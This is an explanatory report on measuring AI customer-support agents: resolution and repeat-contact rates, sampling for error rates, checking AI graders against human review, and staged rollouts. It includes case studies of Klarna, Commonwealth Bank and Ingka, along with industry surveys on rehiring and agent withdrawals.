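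Agent A has the better containment rate but leaves 165 more customers without a solution. It may also cost less to run. If half the customers with unsolved problems come back and each contact with a support worker takes eight minutes, Agent A needs 34 hours of staff time and Agent B needs 43. At $30 an hour, the company saves $270 by using Agent A, or about $1.64 for each additional customer left without a solution. Because Agent A still looks better after the cost of repeat contacts is included, the company also has to count the harm that unsolved problems cause customers.

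### Better measures of support

The five measures below have different weaknesses, so a company should look at them together.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed resolution | Check the records, for example that the refund arrived, or ask the customer | Few customers answer, and some are happy with a wrong answer |
| Repeat contact rate | Link chats, calls and emails from the same customer | Customers who give up don't come back |
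| Complaints | Count them per 1,000 conversations, including those sent to regulators | The number falls if complaining gets harder |
| Error severity | Have reviewers grade each error by the harm it did | Reviewers need a written scale, or they will grade differently |
| Time to discover a fault | Count the days from the first affected customer to the day someone recognised the fault | Faults that nobody has found are missing |

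An agent that makes errors in 2% of conversations may still be fit to work unsupervised if the errors are misstated delivery dates, but not if they are refunds sent to strangers.

The longer a fault goes undiscovered, the more customers it harms. A fault that harms 20 people a day will harm 60 if the company finds it in three days and 840 if the company takes six weeks, as Meta did with a fault in its account recovery tool. To measure discovery time accurately, the company has to search its old logs for the first case, because the first complaint may have come much later.

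These figures mean little without a comparison. An AI agent normally gets the easy requests, so its repeat contact rate is likely to be lower than the support workers' even if it is no better at the job. The fairest comparison comes from randomly assigning requests of the same kind to the AI agent or to support workers.

### Better measures of training

Course completion has the same flaw as containment rate, since a trainee who clicks through every page completes the course even if she learns nothing. The company needs to know how trainees perform with customers and what they can still do months later.

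Suppose 98% of trainees complete course A, averaging 90% on the last day and 70% three months later. Only 91% complete course B, and they average 84% on the last day and 80% three months later. Course A looks better on completion and on the final test, but course B leaves people with more skill after three months. Some of course B's lead could come from its weakest trainees dropping out. If everyone who dropped out of either course would have scored 50%, the three-month averages would be about 70% for A and 77% for B, so B would still be ahead.

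The later test should use new cases of similar difficulty, and trainees should take it without AI. The company can judge their performance at work by the same measures it uses for the AI agent, such as repeat contacts and serious errors. It should route requests to trainees at random during the weeks it measures, because managers tend to give the hardest cases to the people who seem strongest, which would make good trainees look worse.

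### How many conversations to check

If an AI agent's true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 1% error rate and 300 conversations, that chance is about 4.9%, so if reviewers find no errors in 300 conversations, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. For n conversations with no errors, the upper limit at the same confidence is roughly 3 ÷ n.

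| Conversations checked | Errors found | Upper limit on the true rate (95% confidence) | Review time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 15 hours |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 15 hours |
| 300 | 2 | 2.1% | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 150 hours |
| 15,000 | 0 | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 | 750 hours |

These limits assume that reviewers notice every error. If planted-error tests show that they catch only 60%, then finding no errors in 300 cases means only that the true error rate is below about 1.7%. The company would need 500 cases with no errors found to bring the limit back to 1%.

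The sample also has to be random. Software should pick from all finished conversations, including those the customer abandoned, and reviewers shouldn't be able to swap a long conversation for a short one. If reviewers wait a week before reading a conversation, they can see whether the customer came back with the same problem.

A single random sample can easily include too few rare requests. If 90% of conversations are delivery questions, 9% are refunds and 1% are disputed charges, 300 random conversations will include only about three disputes. The company could instead check 300 of each type. Suppose it finds one error among the delivery questions, six among the refunds and 15 among the disputes. The error rates are 0.3%, 2% and 5%. Weighting each rate by that group's share of conversations gives an overall rate of about 0.5%. Adding up the errors without weighting would give 22 in 900,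 or 2.4%, because disputes make up a much larger share of the sample than of real traffic.

Clean cases also count only for the version of the agent that produced them. If the company changes the model halfway through, it has 150 cases for each version, and 150 clean cases rule out only error rates above 2%.

### Searching for severe errors

Random sampling is a slow way to find severe errors. In the earlier staffing example, the AI agent has 10,000 conversations a day and reviewers read 500 of them. If one conversation in 5,000 contains a severe error, the agent makes two a day, and each has a 5% chance of being in the sample. Reviewers would take about ten days on average to find the first one, and by then the agent would have made about 20.

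A targeted search looks for signs of harm in the logs. Software can list payments to destinations new to the account, login changes followed by a message from the previous owner, promises of money with no matching payment, and conversations that led to a complaint. If the search selects 200 conversations a day that include 80% of the severe errors, reviewers could find on average 1.6 of the two severe errors each day in about ten hours of reading, compared with 25 hours for the random sample.

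The company still needs the random sample to estimate the overall error rate. The sample also gives the company some chance of noticing kinds of fault that nobody thought to search for, which it can then add to the search.

### Checking an AI grader against people

A language model can grade all 10,000 conversations, but human review is still needed because the model makes mistakes too. Even a low false alarm rate distorts the result when real errors are rare.

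Suppose 200 of the 10,000 conversations contain an error. The grader correctly flags 160 of these (80%) and wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 good ones (5%), for a total of 650. A report based on its grades would give an error rate of 6.5% when the true rate is 2%. About a quarter of the flagged conversations contain an error.

If the company knows the grader's own error rates, it can correct the figure:

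true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here the true rate is (0.065 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 2%. But a small error in the false alarm rate can change the result substantially. If the company believed the false alarm rate was 4% rather than 5%, it would calculate a true rate of 3.3%.

To measure the grader's error rates, two experienced people should judge a sample of conversations without seeing its grades. The sample has to include conversations that the grader passed, because checking only the flagged ones wouldn't show which errors it missed. It also needs plenty of known errors. If the grader catches 40 out of 50, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. If the sample has too few errors, the company can add some from past cases, as long as it measures the false alarm rate on ordinary conversations.

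Human reviewers and the grader may also make the same mistake as the agent. If all of them work from the same outdated policy page, they will agree on a wrong answer, so the reviewers should check against the current policy and the customer's records. As with AI scoring of trainees, the company should repeat the comparison after every model change and check facts and tone separately.

### Expanding in stages

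A company can use these measures to give an AI agent more freedom in steps, one kind of request at a time. The first step is shadow running, in which the agent decides real cases but customers receive only the support worker's answer. The numbers in the table are starting points for a routine request such as a small refund.

| Stage | Move forward if | Move back if |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | 300 random cases contain no serious error, and the agent makes no more errors than support workers do | Not applicable; fix the agent and start a new set of cases |
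| Prior approval | 1,000 drafts contain no serious error before review | A serious error reaches a customer |
| Monitoring with takeover, for a random 10% of customers | Repeat contacts and complaints are no higher than among customers served by people | A serious error, or three errors in a weekly sample of 100 |
| Later review, for all customers | Not applicable; start the next kind of request at shadow running | The same triggers, or a new model or policy |

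Not every request should reach the last stage. Disputed charges may stay at prior approval for good, and delivery questions can probably skip it.

The company should write down the conditions before it sees any results, because a manager who has promised savings will find reasons to accept an agent that falls just short. It also has to limit how many times an agent can retake the test. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-case test by luck. If the company tests the same agent ten times without changing it, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%.

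To conclude that the rate of repeat contacts is "no higher", the company must compare enough conversations to detect a rise. If 10% of customers normally contact support again, it would need about 3,800 conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. With 500 in each group, it would usually miss that rise and might wrongly conclude that the rate had not increased.

Triggers for moving back also cause false alarms. Suppose the trigger is three or more errors in a weekly sample of 100. If the true error rate is an acceptable 1%, this will happen in about 8% of weeks, or about four times a year. If the rate has risen to 5%, the trigger has an 88% chance of detecting the problem in any given week. A sensible compromise is to check a larger sample within a day when there are three or more errors, and to move the request back immediately after a serious error.

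Moving back also requires enough staff to take over the work. A company that cuts its support staff as soon as the agent reaches later review makes that step hard to reverse. It would be safer to wait through at least one busy season, and to let the team shrink as people leave.

### Klarna

In February 2024, the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. According to the announcement, carried in FF News as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, customer satisfaction was on par with that for human agents, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11. Klarna also said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents.

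The fall in repeat inquiries is the most useful of these figures, but customers who give up don't inquire again either, and Klarna reported the figure itself after only one month. Equal satisfaction is harder to interpret because the assistant probably got the simpler requests. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant, found that it recited documents accurately and quickly handed him over to a human agent. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) quotes him calling it "basically" a filter on the way to customer support.

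The figure of 700 is an estimate of work rather than a count of jobs, and it implies about 3,300 chats per agent each month. According to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said in May 2025 that the assistant handled 1.3 million "errands" a month, work that about 800 people used to do. That is only about 1,600 errands per person. Both figures could be right, since one errand may take several chats, but such estimates depend heavily on what the company counts.

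That same month, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (*Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, The Star, 2025). He wanted customers always to be able to reach a person. Many headlines described this as a retreat from AI.

Klarna's actual change was much smaller, a pilot with two freelance support workers who could log in from home and choose their hours. The company hoped that people like them would eventually replace the few thousand workers it used through outsourcing firms, so the plan would mainly replace some human workers with others. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was "still AI-first" and would not otherwise replace employees who left. Siemiatkowski later denied that the AI had failed and said its use was accelerating.

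Siemiatkowski's explanation for the lower quality may be right, but Klarna published no data showing how far quality fell or whether the AI, the outsourcing or something else caused it. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* says the chatbot struggled with judgement and empathy, but the words it attributes to Siemiatkowski don't go that far. If cost did outweigh quality in Klarna's decisions, a written quality requirement could have stopped the expansion earlier.

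By November 2025 Klarna claimed that the assistant did the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). Siemiatkowski said he didn't think hiring was the right approach at that point, according to Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025). In early 2026 he expected the workforce to fall from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, mostly because the company wouldn't replace people who left. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that the jobs he expected to last were those built on human connection, such as managing retailer relationships.

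Klarna was more cautious with a newer product, a personal assistant that handles shopping, returns and bookings, which it announced in *From returns to restaurant bookings* in November 2026. The assistant drafts email replies for the user to approve. Only a small group of early users had access, and others could join a waiting list. This resembles a staged rollout, although a waiting list is also good publicity, and the announcement doesn't say what results would lead Klarna to let more people in.

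### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot that sorts incoming calls. The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising. Its *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* describes managers offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

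On 21 August the bank reversed the decision, apologised and let the workers stay, move to another role or leave with a payment. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". According to the union, management had failed to consider that an increase in calls would continue for several months.

Both sides' figures could be correct, because a bot can save 2,000 calls a week while total calls rise for another reason. Yet saving 2,000 calls would hardly have justified the cuts even if the total had stayed level. If each of the 45 workers has 30 productive hours a week, they have 1,350 hours in total, so the saved calls would have to average about 40 minutes to replace them all. At eight minutes each, the calls would replace about nine workers. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45, but it didn't publish its calculation.

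The reversal is therefore evidence that the staffing forecast was wrong, not that the voice bot worked poorly. Nobody reported how many callers the bot misdirected or how many had to call again. Running the bot for a few more months with the same staff would have exposed the mistake and damaged trust less than the dispute did.

CommBank kept automating. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that hundreds of people who answered the bank's chats through Nutun, an outsourcing company in Johannesburg, had lost their jobs as AI took over more conversations. Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* reports that by May the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee's help. Without confirmation that those customers got what they needed, this figure may be little more than a containment rate.

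The union said that automation had affected only six of the roughly 120 other roles the bank cut in April 2026, according to The Business Times' *Australia’s biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push*.

Which failures become public also depends on whether the workers were the bank's employees or its contractors. The 45 employees had a union that could demand call figures before a tribunal. Outsourced workers in another country are less likely to force a reversal, so their absence from lists of reversals doesn't show that their jobs were unnecessary.

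### Companies that cut staff and report success

Klarna presents its smaller workforce as a success. Between the last quarters of 2022 and 2025, its revenue grew by 104%, its operating expenses fell by 8% and its headcount fell by 49%. These results make it hard to argue that the company had to abandon automation. They don't show how much AI contributed, because Klarna also outsourced more work, and growth in the United States raised revenue. They are even weaker evidence about AI in support, since Klarna's headcount doesn't seem to include its outsourced support workers.

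Microsoft has cut its customer service workforce, including contractors, from about 50,000 to 40,000 in recent years, according to Bloomberg reporting in Information Age. Microsoft built Commonwealth Bank's support platform with the bank, so it has a commercial interest in people believing that such cuts work.

Both companies may well be serving customers as well as before with fewer people. To show this, they would need to publish figures on repeat contacts, serious errors and complaints for similar requests before and after the change. Few companies publish these figures, whether they are reporting a success or a reversal.

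### Ingka's retraining of support workers

Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, has a chatbot that can handle about 47% of customer service enquiries. The company retrained many of the affected workers as interior design advisers instead of cutting around 8,500 jobs, according to IBTimes UK. Its design business brought in €1.3 billion in 2024.

Ingka's choice avoids some of the problems at the other two companies. If the chatbot gets worse, people who know the customers and products still work there, and some could return to support. But that depends on whether they stay in practice and whether there is enough demand for their new role to keep them employed.

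The evidence for the policy is thin. IBTimes UK doesn't report how many people retrained, how many left, or what share of the €1.3 billion came from the retrained workers. That figure is revenue, not profit, and the design business might have grown with newly hired advisers instead. Few companies have another service to sell that suits former support workers so well. An energy supplier, for example, might need only a few of them to advise on insulation.

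### Surveys and forecasts of rehiring

Robert Half, a staffing firm that earns money when companies hire, surveyed 2,000 hiring managers in the United States. According to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*, 32% said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later refilled it. Of those, 40% said AI couldn't replace the organisational knowledge they had lost, 38% had needed more human oversight or quality control than expected, and 35% had gained less productivity than expected.

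A manager at a company with 10,000 employees would count towards the 32% even if the company had refilled only one job. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of AI-related cuts that companies reversed, which someone planning a cut would want to know. It is also hard to reconcile with Gartner's survey, in which only 20% of service leaders had reduced staff because of AI. Both surveys could be right, since they covered different people and different kinds of job, but the 32% is for all occupations and shouldn't be applied to support departments.

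Gartner (2026) forecast in February that half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work by 2027, under different job titles. If its 20% figure is right, that would be about one service department in ten. The forecast will be hard to check because it depends on judging whether, for example, a new "customer success adviser" does similar work to a former support worker. In the same release, Gartner's Kathy Ross said that wider economic conditions had influenced most of the recent cuts. If so, a better economy could bring the jobs back even where the AI worked well.

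In an earlier forecast, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 half of the organisations expecting large cuts to their service workforce would abandon those plans. The release also cites a poll of 163 service leaders, 95% of whom planned to keep human agents. The poll is weaker support for the forecast than the 95% figure suggests, because a company that cuts 90 of its 100 support workers is still keeping human agents. Gartner also sells advice on these decisions, which gives it a reason to publish striking forecasts, though they may still be right.

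People who repeat a forecast can also end up reporting it as fact. IBTimes UK, citing CNBC, says that around half of companies that replaced employees with AI have already gone through a costly reversal. This claim is so similar to Gartner's prediction that readers should look for the original survey before relying on the figure.

Reversals show that companies often cut staff before they know how much work will remain, but they don't prove that automation fails in general. A company might cut its team from 100 to 60, find that this is too few, and hire ten people back. The AI still does work that used to take 30 people. Dramatic reversals are also more likely to make the news than a department that automates delivery questions and quietly stops replacing employees who leave.

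### Why better supervision can mean more withdrawals

Sinch, which sells communications software to businesses, commissioned a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports that 74% said they had shut down or rolled back a customer-facing AI agent because of a governance failure. Among organisations that described their safeguards as fully mature, the figure was 81%. The leading causes were exposure of customer data (31%), invented answers or risks to the brand (22%) and a lack of records to audit (16%).

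Sinch's explanation is that better-equipped companies see failures sooner, so they can withdraw agents more often even if their safeguards work. Suppose two companies each have three serious faults a year in their agents, and each withdraws an agent whenever it notices such a fault. If the first company notices 30% of these faults, it has a 66% chance of withdrawing an agent at least once in the year (1 − 0.7³). If the second notices 70%, its chance is 97% (1 − 0.3³). The second company looks worse, although its agents are equally good and its customers are safer.

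The survey can't establish that this is the reason. Companies with mature safeguards may run more agents or give them riskier work, and some may have built their safeguards because of an earlier failure. Respondents also rated the maturity of their own safeguards. Sinch has an interest in the result too, since its chief product officer argues that communications providers should supply much of the safety software that companies now build themselves.

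A company can therefore learn very little about its agents from withdrawals alone. It should also record how long each fault lasted and how many customers it harmed. If withdrawals rise while both figures fall, supervision is probably improving. If the harm rises as well, the agent is getting worse or has too much freedom. The 74% also covers anything from a pause to a permanent shutdown, and 98% of respondents were increasing their investment in AI, so most evidently didn't see a withdrawal as a reason to give up.

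### The cost of expanding too early

Withdrawing a bad agent doesn't necessarily bring its customers back. Suppose a company launches an agent to 10,000 customers and 20% of them have a bad experience. If only 27% of those customers are willing to try it again, as in Gartner's customer survey, the company loses about 1,460 users. If it delays the launch until only 5% will have a bad experience, it loses about 365.

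People's stated views of chatbots do not reliably predict whether they will use them. *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 49% of surveyed customers would have been willing to use a chatbot if the company had provided one, but only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest contact with customer service. Gartner's Eric Keller attributes the difference to past experiences, but some of those customers may have dealt with a company that had no chatbot. People who say they would never try a chatbot again might still use one at midnight, when no support worker is available.

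Keller advises companies to start with requests that the chatbot has a proven record of resolving and to expand only once it performs reliably. The survey didn't test that advice, but launching too early is riskier than waiting. If a company launches too early, many of its customers may ignore the improved version, whereas waiting another month only adds a month of support workers' pay.
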